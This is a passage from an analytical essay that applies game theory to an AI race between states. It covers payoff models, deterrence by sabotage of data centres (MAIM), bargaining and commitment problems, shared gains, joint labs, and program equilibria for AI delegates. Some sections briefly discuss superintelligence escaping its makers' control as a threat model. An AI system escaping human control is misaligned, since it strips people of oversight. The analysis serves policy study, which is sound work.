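| Winner's advantage halved to 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.9 |
| Uncertainty doubled to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Risk from racing cut to 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |

The 15 percent figure is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Median estimates for extinction alone are often about 5 percent. Respondents estimated how likely such outcomes are, but the model depends on how much likelier a race would make them. It also assumes that a pause removes the risk completely.

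C matters even more, and the relevant value is how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. The preprint argues that this perceived severity is rising, citing a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British AI safety summit in 2023. These are signs of concern, but none of them shows that a government thinks a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad as losing, let alone nine times. Two of the preprint's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letter and has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. The preprint itself concludes that competition still dominates.

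### The assumptions behind racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use a different argument to conclude that states face a trust dilemma. They accept the usual assumptions of those who advocate racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They then argue that these assumptions imply racing is extremely dangerous for the racer.

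If a project could undo a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival might attack before the project was finished. A racing state could avoid this only if the rival had not noticed what superintelligence meant, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival expected to win. If the rival has not noticed, there is no race to join. Secrecy is unlikely because the project would need large data centres and many people. And if the rival expects to win, the race must be so close that no one has time to spare for safety.

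The same assumptions make a loss of control worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every army would be an extreme threat to its own makers if it escaped their control. A decisive lead would also probably require a very sudden jump in ability, leaving little time to develop new ways to control the system. Even if control held, the few people in charge would gain enormous power over their fellow citizens, which would be at odds with racing to protect democracy.

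Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting game with payoffs of 10 each for mutual restraint, 1 each for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for being left behind. With these numbers, a state should restrain itself if it thinks its rival is at least 11 percent likely to do the same. They conclude that checks on compliance could be good enough even if they were far from perfect.

But another of their examples requires much more trust. In it, the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and it regards a Chinese military advantage as no better than a loss of control, so it builds. To hold back, it would need to be at least 90 percent sure that China would not build. The trust a state needs can be 11 percent or 90 percent depending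 on payoffs that nobody has measured, so calling the situation a trust dilemma does not settle whether restraint is possible.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the military advantage of reaching some level of AI first. The first state to do so might dominate rivals far behind it but not rivals one step behind. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, which better software cannot produce quickly. A state that is behind can copy the leader's methods or steal its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Very fast AI self-improvement might still open a large gap, but it would also make it more likely that no state remained in control.

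They too express the argument in payoffs, starting from a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the dangers of a race, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because of doubts about a decisive advantage. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, since a state would still do just as well by racing against a restrained rival and better by racing against a racing one. But they do not subtract anything from racing alone for the danger that a single racer creates. Any such loss would make racing alone worth less than mutual restraint and produce a trust dilemma.

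Losing control of an AI powerful enough to subdue a nuclear-armed rival would be disastrous, while coming first with a weaker one is worth less. The case for racing is strongest between these extremes, where AI gives a large and lasting advantage but remains controllable even when its makers rush. Neither paper shows that such AI is impossible.

Both papers also warn against assuming that a rival's choice is fixed. In a trust dilemma, a state that starts racing gives its rival a reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, talent still moved between countries, and developers were releasing many leading models openly. If they were right, predictions of an inevitable race could have helped cause one.

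### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

States could also restrain one another by threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a balance called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state would not try to build superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, through strikes on its data centres. The paper presents this as an analysis of a situation that may soon exist, not a call for attacks.

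Suppose that in the basic table, which has no shared hazard, successful sabotage cuts a lone racer's payoff from 5 to 1. Racing alone is then worth less than mutual restraint if the chance of successful sabotage is above 50 percent. In the RAND model of mutual sabotage, by contrast, the states actually carry out the attacks.

Deterrence requires a believable threat of war. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. Officials may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until late in its development. They might accept the risk of war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, but deterrence would then work only at a very dangerous moment.

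Cyberattacks might not do enough damage either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even states at war have carried out few cyberattacks with severe effects, and a major AI project could use its own systems to find and fix weaknesses. If sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system might then fire on a data centre and start a nuclear crisis.

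MAIM would probably also weaken over time, because as algorithms and chips improve, developers may no longer need huge data centres that an enemy can find and hit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still think deterrence deserves study because it could buy time for safety work, but they cannot say whether it would make nuclear escalation more or less likely than an open race would.

### When states disagree about the danger

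All these arguments are weaker if only one side is afraid. Suppose state A believes that any racing lowers each state's payoff by 3, as in the hazard-adjusted table, but state B puts the loss at 1. B expects 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, so it races if A holds back. It also races if A races, because it expects 0 from racing and −1 from restraint. A would have kept to an agreement, but it can work out that B will race. It then races too, because it expects −2 from racing and −3 from being left behind.

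If A also believes that a second racer would add 2 to the loss, A gives way and gets −3, while B expects 4. The shared danger makes this close to a game of chicken. A's greater fear helps B, so B has a reason to seem unconcerned even if it is worried.

When there are more developers, the least cautious one can decide the outcome for all, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a system safe, the probability that at least one would go ahead would be 65 percent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

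States may agree on the odds and still disagree about which outcome is worse. The physicist Arthur Compton said of the first atomic test that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference. These preferences correspond to a high and a low C in the model by Roussel and colleagues, who give both states the same C. They leave differing beliefs to future work, so their model does not cover the case that most threatens its conclusion.

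Some people also see the danger as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large enough lead to use part of it for safety at the critical moment. *Racing to the Precipice* gives this some support, since a longer lead lets the leader be safer. But the plan works only if China accepts being left behind without attacking and the US government is willing to use its lead for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little sign of concern for safety in the Trump administration.

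A laggard may keep racing even if it fears a catastrophe as much as the leader does. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with a capability gap of 0.2 and the same values as before for W (1) and σ (0.1), the laggard has a 12 percent chance of winning if both states pause and a 38 percent chance if it races while the leader pauses. Once C is above about 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between these values, the laggard's racing exposes both states to the risk of catastrophe. If the loser could count on half of what the winner gets, the laggard would pause at a C of about 1.3.

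## The case that shared gains can pay for an agreement

Some writers hope that the wealth AI creates could pay for an agreement, because a state that is behind has less reason to race if it can count on a good share of what the winner gets. If AI made everyone vastly richer, each state could have most of what it wants without dominating anyone, and trying to dominate would add little and be very dangerous.

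### How abundance shrinks the prize

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, calls this prospect "Paretotopian". The word comes from "Pareto improvement", economists' term for a change that benefits someone and harms no one. The argument relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a state gains less from each further dollar as it gets richer.

Suppose two equally rich states value each doubling of their wealth as much as the last. If AI multiplies the world's wealth by ten and they share it equally, each gains 77 percent as much value as it would by taking everything. The figure is 91 percent if wealth grows a thousandfold and 95 percent if it grows a millionfold. Without growth, a state can get richer only at the other's expense.

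In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler gives each state a payoff of 95 if both seek security through defence. A state that achieves domination gets 100 and its victim gets −100. If both try for domination, each could end up with either payoff. Gambling between 100 and −100 is better than a certain 95 only if the chance of success is above 97.5 percent.

These payoffs still form a prisoner's dilemma if a state that seeks domination is sure to defeat one that doesn't. Against a cooperative rival, a state gets 100 by seeking domination and 95 by cooperating. Against a rival that seeks domination, it gets −100 by cooperating and an average of 0 by also seeking domination, since it is equally likely to win or lose. In a repeated game, states can sustain cooperation if they give the next round at least 5 percent of the weight of the current one, compared with 50 percent in the basic table. But lasting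 domination ends the game, so no one can punish the winner in a later round.

Drexler proposes making domination very hard to achieve. He expects advanced AI to let states design and build defensive weapons on an enormous scale, with limits on their use that rivals could verify. He thinks leaders now believe such security is technically impossible, and since no state accepts subordination, an arms race looks to them like the only realistic choice. Military institutions built around winning and the fear that a rival will exploit any concession are also obstacles.

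He uses "coercive cooperation" to mean pressing a rival to accept an arrangement that benefits both sides. He would rely mainly on warnings about what will happen anyway, such as the growing danger of an uncontrolled race. Threats are less credible and more provocative, because the punishment may also hurt the state that carries it out. His plan would let states keep their arms industries, because the same contractors and agencies could build the defensive systems.

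However, Drexler also says a state that understands the offer but refuses it may be showing hostile intent, and that a military build-up would be a natural response. A government that refused because it doubted the technology would then face the build-up it feared. The defences would also have to work before either side gained a decisive lead.

The wealth to be shared may also be smaller than expected. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that people's limited capacity to check what AI systems produce will cap the value that societies get from them. Measured output could then rise sharply while useful output grew much more slowly. If wealth grew tenfold rather than a millionfold, a state could still get a good deal more by dominating others than by sharing. Drexler concedes that his figures may undervalue the pleasure of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred territory.

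### Why a surplus does not guarantee a deal

The economics of war offers a more general reason for optimism and an explanation of why that optimism often fails. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight, given that both sides could avoid the losses of war by agreeing on the likely result beforehand.

Suppose states A and B dispute an income of 1 unit per period, and each gives the next period 0.9 times the weight of the current one. The whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A would win a war with probability 0.7, and war would cost each side 1. A therefore expects 7 − 1 = 6 from fighting, and B expects 3 − 1 = 2. Any division that gives A between 6 and 8 is better for both than war. The width of this bargaining range, 2, equals the total cost of fighting. An AI race also wastes money and creates danger, so there should be agreements that both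 racers prefer to racing.

Fearon identified two main reasons why states can fail to reach such agreements. They may hide or exaggerate their strength and resolve to get better terms, or one of them may later have reason to break the deal. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how a large and rapid shift in power can cause a war even when both sides know everything relevant.

Suppose A's chance of winning will fall from 0.7 to 0.3 next period, perhaps because B is about to obtain much more capable AI. B would gladly promise A 7 of the 10 units of value today, leaving itself 3, which is more than the 2 it expects from war. But next period B will be able to get 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 by fighting, so it will not settle for less. That leaves at most 4 for A. Even if B hands over the whole unit in the current period, peace is worth at most

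1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6

to A, which can get 6 by fighting now. A attacks, although a binding promise would have left both better off.

A smaller or slower shift would leave room for peace. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, peace could be worth up to 6.4 to A. If the chance fell by 0.1 per period, B could give A the whole income during the four periods of decline, and peace could be worth up to about 6.06 to A, which is barely enough. A sudden jump in AI capability would therefore be harder to bargain over than gradual progress.

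It also matters who would get the new wealth after a war. Suppose AI doubles the income to 2 units from next period on. If the winner of a war would get the doubled income, fighting now is worth 12.3 to A and peace at most 7.3, so the advantage of fighting grows from 1.4 to 5. If war would destroy the extra income, fighting is still worth 6, but peace could be worth as much as 13.6. Shared wealth therefore supports peace when nobody can seize it. A quick victory that left chip factories and trade intact would be closer to the first case, and a war that ruined them would be closer to the second.

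Better information does not solve this problem. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted, because it could not accept a settlement that would satisfy him.

### When states mind their rivals' gains

A state may also refuse a profitable deal because its rival would profit too. Political scientists call this a concern with relative gains. Suppose that each state in the basic table values an outcome at its own payoff minus k times its rival's. A state cares only about its own payoff when k is 0, and only about the difference between the two payoffs when k is 1.

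Mutual restraint is then worth 3 − 3k to each state and mutual racing 1 − k, so the benefit of restraint over racing is 2(1 − k). Racing alone is still worth 5, because the rival gets 0. With the threat of permanent racing, restraint lasts if the weight on the next round is at least

(5 − (3 − 3k)) / (5 − (1 − k)) = (2 + 3k)/(4 + k).

| k | Benefit of mutual restraint over mutual racing | Weight on the next round needed |
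|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

When k is 1, restraint is impossible in practice, because a state would have to value the next round as highly as the current one and would gain nothing by waiting. Increasing every state's wealth by the same amount cannot change this, because the increases cancel out. When k is lower, a larger surplus still helps. If mutual restraint gave each state 4.5 instead of 3, the weight a state must place on the next round when k is 0.5 would fall from 0.78 to about 0.61.

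Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states always care to some extent about gaps in gains, and care more when the partner is a rival than when it is an ally. In his formula, a state subtracts k times its rival's lead from its own payoff. This is the same as the rule above on a different scale, with his k of 1 corresponding to 0.5 here. However large k becomes, the corresponding value here stays below 1, the point at which restraint becomes impossible. Grieco's position therefore implies that cooperation is difficult but not hopeless.

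Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that relative gains matter much less when there are many states. A state that refuses a deal with one partner falls behind other states that accept deals, so refusing is a poor way to protect its position. His argument is weaker for AI if the United States and China are so far ahead that each is mainly concerned about falling behind the other.

Powell, also in 1991, explained the concern about relative gains without assuming that states care about them for their own sake. If fighting would do a rival little enough harm, it can use a larger gain today to attack successfully later, so even a state that wants only its own welfare has to consider the gap. The gap matters less if fighting would be very destructive. Nuclear weapons make war between great powers very destructive, which should keep k low. But AI that could disable a nuclear deterrent would reduce the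 harm its owner would suffer in a war, and k could then rise just when the shared gains were largest.

### Paying with knowledge instead of money

A leader could offer a laggard money, medicines, access to its AI systems or a share of its technical knowledge in exchange for restraint. The leader could cut off online access to an AI system at any moment, but it could not take back technical knowledge it had already shared.

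*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, models an exchange of knowledge for restraint. Two states do research, and each discovery brings benefits and might be "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race between them. Research can also cause accidents that harm both. Under the agreement, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes one of its older ones to the laggard, so its lead stays the same. If either state breaks the agreement, the race resumes.

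The laggard gets the leader's technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach the breakthrough first. Both face fewer accidents because only one is experimenting. But the agreement may work only if the laggard is neither too close nor too far behind. In one example where defeat is very damaging, both cooperate when the gap is two discoveries. If the gap is one, the laggard would rather try to win, and if it is three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share.

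Higher stakes can make this agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing in the example from 4 per period to 1, no gap between the leader and the laggard made an agreement possible. The laggard was willing to give up at any gap, but the leader wouldn't keep sharing because it had too little to fear from a race.

Paying a laggard to stop racing can fail in cases where sharing knowledge would work. If the leader pays cash but shares no discoveries, the gap grows until the laggard can no longer usefully return to the race, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing before the gap gets that wide, and a leader that foresees the laggard's return will stop paying even earlier, so the agreement can collapse at the outset. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough that its threat to resume racing stays credible.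 Stafford and Trager find that cash is most likely to fail this way when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is far off. For other values in their model, only cash works.

Their historical example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. States without the bomb, several of which could have built one within a decade, objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The final text of 1968 also promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Today only nine states have nuclear weapons, although around 40 could build them.

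The treaty supports the model only moderately. Alliances also discouraged states from building bombs, and one historian, Swango, denies that the United States saw itself as giving civilian help in exchange for the treaty. Some studies find that states that receive civilian help are more likely to seek weapons, although one of these also finds that joining the treaty makes a weapons programme less likely. The knowledge a state receives in return for restraint can therefore also help it pursue weapons.

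The model also leaves out what happens after the breakthrough. It assumes that the leader keeps its final discovery and the laggard is permanently worse off for losing. A laggard that expected the leader to dominate it might attack before the end, as in Powell's example, but the model doesn't allow this. Sharing along the way can postpone a fight over the final discovery without settling who gets it.

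### Can a decisive advantage be divided?

Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because states can usually add side payments, link several issues, take turns or draw lots. Such arrangements might let states share even military supremacy, although two states cannot both dominate each other. In the earlier example, before any shift in power, a lottery that gave A the whole prize with probability 0.7 would be worth 7 to A and 3 to B, compared with 6 and 2 from war. But if A lost the draw, it would get nothing by accepting the result and would still expect 6 from fighting. Powell concludes that disputes over apparently indivisible prizes are another case of the commitment problem.

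In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose giving both countries the same technology at the same time. They argue that AI disarmament would sacrifice too much, because models with military uses could also cure diseases and create great wealth. But once a model exists, a second country can use it without leaving less for the first. A promise to share models would not be credible, since a state could secretly keep a better one. They therefore propose merging leading American and Chinese developers into a jointly funded laboratory that stays ahead of all others. Each country would get its own version of the laboratory's model.

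A model is of little use without chips to run it, and chips, unlike software, cannot serve two users at once. Goldstein and Salib propose that the two governments split this computing power roughly equally. The country with more chips would have to give up a real advantage, and both would have to know how many chips the other had.

Equal access could also make a breakdown more dangerous. Either country could try to improve the shared model in secret, and if the agreement collapsed, the two would resume the race almost level. In *Racing to the Precipice*, hostile rivals that know they are level take no precautions. The joint laboratory would give each side less to fear from the other while it lasted, but a state planning for its failure would still want a private project as a backup.

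### Promising not to dominate

A leader that does not share its advantage might instead promise not to use it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They use "restraint" to mean this promise, not slower development. The promise is meant to stop a frightened rival from attacking before the United States gains its advantage.

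In their simplest model, the rival first decides whether to attack. If it holds back, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive government would gain V_D by doing so, compared with keeping the peace, and would pay a penalty m for breaking its promise. It keeps the promise only if

V_D ≤ m.

States will struggle to create a large enough m through ordinary diplomacy. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an enemy, and a state that dominates the world need not worry much about its reputation abroad. Sums that look huge today may seem trivial after AI has enriched the country. Even if current leaders are sincere, their successors may not be, and leaders' aims may change once domination comes within reach.

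Paying a large sum in advance does not help, because the government loses the money whatever it does later. An aggressive government would pay it too, to avoid an attack and dominate afterwards. A deposit that the United States would lose only if it broke its word is more promising. Patell and Guest suggest keeping American AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize or destroy them, while American users keep running them remotely. But the deposit would have to be very large, and a state strong enough to subdue its rival might take the chips back.

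The United States could also try to make domination technically impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it or weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. Rivals would have to confirm that these limits worked and that no unrestricted systems existed elsewhere. A limited AI might also help design an unrestricted successor. Patell and Guest think that reliable refusal is an unsolved technical problem, and that the United States is currently very unlikely to accept the most ambitious measures.

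The abundance Drexler describes could make a promise much easier to keep, because V_D is only the extra value of domination over peace. If peace is worth 95 and domination 100, V_D is 5, and a modest penalty is enough to deter a government from breaking the promise. If a government thinks peace would be worth only 20, V_D is 80, and the penalty must be much larger. Shared gains and penalties can work together, but only if the government that eventually holds the advantage values peace as highly as Drexler does.

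A rival can hold back from attacking without being certain that the United States won't dominate it. Suppose it would lose 20 in a war to stop American AI and 100 if it were dominated. It should attack only if it thinks domination is more than 20 percent likely. If it sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it, the combined chance is 12.5 percent, and it should wait. Patell and Guest think such uncertainty makes their proposals more realistic. Temporary measures could also be enough if the rival expects to catch up.

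### When cooperation speeds up the danger

An agreement can be fair, profitable and credible and still make a catastrophe more likely. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) extends Tan's model of preemption to developers that pool chips, data and technical discoveries. Joint work raises the value of each developer's AI, so both deploy sooner and have less time for safety research.

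In this model, the chance that an AI is safe after τ years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of research progress. If λ is 0.1, ten years of research give a 63 percent chance of safety. If cooperation cuts the wait to five years, the chance falls to 39 percent. If each participant loses 100 in a catastrophe, the expected loss for each rises from 37 to 61. Safety research would have to progress twice as fast to restore the original level of risk.

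Kapelko proposes an intermediary that arranges cooperation and charges a fee equal to the extra expected damage. The fees would pay for safety research. Developers would join voluntarily because the intermediary would find partners and check compliance for them, and because those that bypassed it would lose access to future deals.

This objection applies more to some forms of sharing than to others. Giving a rival medicines or a share of profits need not speed up AI development, while merging the best researchers and the largest stocks of chips probably would. Goldstein and Salib expect a joint laboratory to be more careful because it would not fear being overtaken, but this requires the laboratory to actually slow down. Kapelko's remedy also fails if too much of the safety research makes AI more capable, because each new deal would then advance capabilities more than it improved safety.

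## The case that capable AI could find and keep agreements

Two governments can both want to avoid a race and still fail to agree, because nobody has thought of terms they would both accept or because neither trusts the other to keep them. Some researchers expect capable AI systems to help with both problems. They reason that better agreements usually exist, and that AI systems could search through more options than diplomats can, model the other side more accurately and bind themselves to what they promise. If so, states could keep agreements that would collapse today.

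### Finding terms both sides would accept

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes the abilities AI would need to find and keep agreements. It begins by arguing that pure conflict is rare. If two players have two choices each and only the ranking of outcomes matters, there are 144 different games, and in the vast majority the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player almost always creates another chance to cooperate, even if only for two players to cooperate against the third. This argument counts possible games rather than real disputes, so it is weak evidence about governments. Fearon's point that war wastes resources is a better reason to expect that two rivals have something to gain from a deal.

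People can miss a good outcome even when they hardly disagree. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, two researchers each choose a topic. One prefers a particular topic whatever happens, and the other will work on anything as long as they work together. With the example's payoffs, the flexible researcher picks her colleague's preferred topic only if she thinks he is at least 52 percent likely to pick it. If she misjudges his preferences, they end up working apart, which neither wanted. An adviser that understood his preferences would solve the problem.

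Preparing for pandemics is a harder case. States would gain a great deal from shared disease surveillance and pooled supplies, but they have to divide the costs in a way each finds fair, admit to outbreaks they would rather hide, and keep sharing supplies during a crisis, when their own citizens want them.

AI could help with the first of these difficulties by predicting which terms each government would accept. It could also propose arrangements that nobody has tried. Dafoe and colleagues point out that keeping an existing arrangement is easier than moving to a new one, because the parties have to imagine how the new one would work. A system that could reason through many strategies might find new equilibria in which everyone does better. But most games have far too many strategies to search completely, and a system with a faulty model of the world could recommend a bad deal with confidence.

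Better communication helps more in some games than in others. In a trust dilemma, a state that announces restraint has a reason to follow through if its rival believes it, so talking may be enough. In chicken, talking helps less because each side gains by pretending not to hear the other. Cryptography could let a state answer one question about its data without revealing the rest, which would make some honest answers less risky. AI negotiators and mediators, which researchers have begun to test, rely mainly on understanding and communication.

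Neither ability solves the prisoner's dilemma, where both states already know everything relevant. A conditional commitment does help, whereas an unconditional promise to restrain does not, even if it is binding. If State B can bind itself to restrain if and only if State A restrains, A must choose between payoffs of 3 and 1, so it restrains. American states have tried something similar in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which each member promises its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states promise the same. However, those states share a federal government, unlike rival countries.

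### Programs that cooperate with their copies

Software offers a way to make conditional commitments without a court. Suppose two governments each hand their decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proposed a short program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise.

If both governments submit this program, the two texts match, both states restrain, and each gets 3. A government that submits anything else faces a program that races, so it gets 1 at most. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The states play only once, but they don't need a later round to punish cheating because the punishment is built into the program.

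This only works if the texts are identical. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two governments whose engineers wrote their programs separately would end up racing even if both wanted restraint. They could agree on a text beforehand, but a small mistake in copying it would have the same result.

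### Programs that look for a proof

A more robust program would base its choice on what its rival does, not on how the rival's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs that do this by searching for a mathematical proof. The simplest program restrains if it can prove that the other program will restrain against it, and races otherwise. A rival therefore cannot exploit it by racing while it restrains.

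It is less obvious that two such programs would cooperate with each other, because each one's behaviour depends on finding a proof about the other's. One might expect both proof searches to fail and both states to race.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, shows that the searches succeed. According to the theorem, anyone who can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs restrain. If there were a proof of P, each program would find it and restrain, so P would be true. Anyone who reads the code can prove this if-then statement. By Löb's theorem, there is therefore a proof of P, so the programs find it and both restrain.

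No real program can search through every possible proof. Critch showed that the result still holds for a program that checks only proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

Small changes in the design can reverse the outcome. A program that shows restraint unless it can prove that its rival will race seems more trusting than the first one, but two copies of it race. The argument is the same as before, with P now the statement that both programs race. If there were a proof of P, each program would find it and race, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof of P. What happens when the trusting program meets the suspicious one was an open question until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled it with a computer-checked proof in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Governments would rely on much longer programs, whose behaviour would be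 even harder to predict.

### Programs that simulate each other

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that does not need proofs. With a small probability, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates what the other program would do against it and does the same.

Suppose both states submit this program with e at 0.1. State A's program has a 10 percent chance of restraining immediately. If it doesn't, it simulates B's program, which also has a 10 percent chance of restraining immediately and otherwise simulates A's program, and so on. The chain has a 10 percent chance of ending at each step, so it lasts ten steps on average and exceeds 50 only about 0.5 percent of the time. The last program in the chain always restrains, and every program before it copies that choice, so both states restrain and each gets 3.

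A rival that always races does much worse. The program restrains with probability e, which gives the rival 5, and otherwise copies its racing, which gives it 1. The rival therefore expects

5e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 4e.

This is 1.4 when e is 0.1. It reaches 3, the payoff from mutual restraint, when e is 0.5, so a state gains nothing by switching to permanent racing if e is 0.5 or less.

A rival could also race only some of the time. If it restrains with probability q, the program restrains with probability e + (1 − e)q, and the rival expects

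1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)q − (1 − e)q².

When e is at most one third, the rival's expected payoff is highest at q = 1, so it does best by always restraining. Above one third, it does slightly better by racing occasionally. When e is 0.4, for example, a rival that restrains about 83 percent of the time has an expected payoff of 3.02. The safe limit for the basic table is therefore one third, not one half. In Oesterheld's own example, the payoff for racing alone is 4 instead of 5, and the limit is two thirds. These limits are far above the small values of e that anyone would choose, although a smaller e means longer chains and more computing.

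Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the repeated-game strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. The simulation replaces the previous round, and 1 − e has the same role as δ, the weight on the next round. A state that would show restraint only because it expects to meet its rival again can therefore show restraint in a single meeting if each side's program can run the other's.

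Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, proved that the simulating program and several proof-based programs all cooperate with one another, in some cases only with suitable settings. Only the program that demands an exact copy does not cooperate with the rest. So two governments would not need to agree on a design, which removes much of the weakness in Tennenholtz's original idea.

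Both methods have limits that matter for states. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do, and the most capable AI systems are neural networks. Simulation requires no proofs, but it breaks down with more than two players. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so if e is 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average and their number tends to grow without end. The simulations are certain to end only if e is at least one half, which in the basic table is high enough for a rival to exploit. An agreement between the United States and China alone would avoid this problem, but one that included other AI powers would need a different design.

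### Making a failed negotiation less costly

A government may also want to use an AI delegate in a dispute where the two sides want different things and might clash. It is hard to know which instructions would help without being able to predict how the delegates will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of someone who can either let Alice and Bob play chicken or give them five dollars each. The better choice depends on how they would play chicken, which is hard to predict because the game has more than one equilibrium.

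Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, look for "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to a game that help the governments, or "principals", and leave none of them worse off, however their delegates would have played the original game. The principals make such a change by jointly limiting what their delegates may do and changing the payoffs that the delegates pursue.

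Suppose delegates from two states are dividing a supply of AI chips. If both yield, each state gets a payoff of 3. If one insists on a larger share and the other yields, the insisting delegate's state gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both insist, the talks collapse, the states sabotage each other's data centres and each gets −10. In one equilibrium, each delegate insists one time in six, and each state gets 2.5 on average.

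Now suppose the governments ban sabotage, so that a collapse leads only to a suspension of trade and each state gets −2. The ban makes a collapse less harmful, but it also gives the delegates less reason to avoid one, so they insist half the time in the corresponding equilibrium and each state expects only 1.5.

The solution is to ban sabotage and tell both delegates to treat a collapse as if each state still lost 10. The delegates then face a game with the same structure as the original. If they play it the same way, each still insists one time in six, and the talks still collapse one time in 36. But each state now loses 2 in a collapse instead of 10, so its expected payoff rises from 2.5 to about 2.72. Nobody needs to know the one-in-six figure in advance, since both states lose less whenever the talks collapse and the outcome is otherwise unchanged.

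The improvement is small here because collapses are rare, and it would be larger between delegates that often clashed. It does not make an agreement more likely. It also depends on the assumption that delegates play games with the same structure in the same way.

Each government also has a strong reason to cheat. If one secretly tells its delegate the true loss from a collapse, that delegate will always insist, because its rival still yields five times out of six. The cheating state's expected payoff is then about 3.83, and the honest state's is about −0.33. Each government therefore has to be able to check the other's instructions, just as it does with programs that are supposed to show restraint.

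In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) build the same idea into programs that can read each other. In a process called renegotiation, each program works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the plans would produce a wasteful clash, both switch to an outcome at least as good for each side. A government could keep its tough opening position and still avoid some of the damage from a clash with an equally tough rival.

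### Many equilibria and the race to commit first

Mutual racing is still an equilibrium when programs can read each other, as it is in the repeated game, because a government can do no better than race if the other side's program always races.

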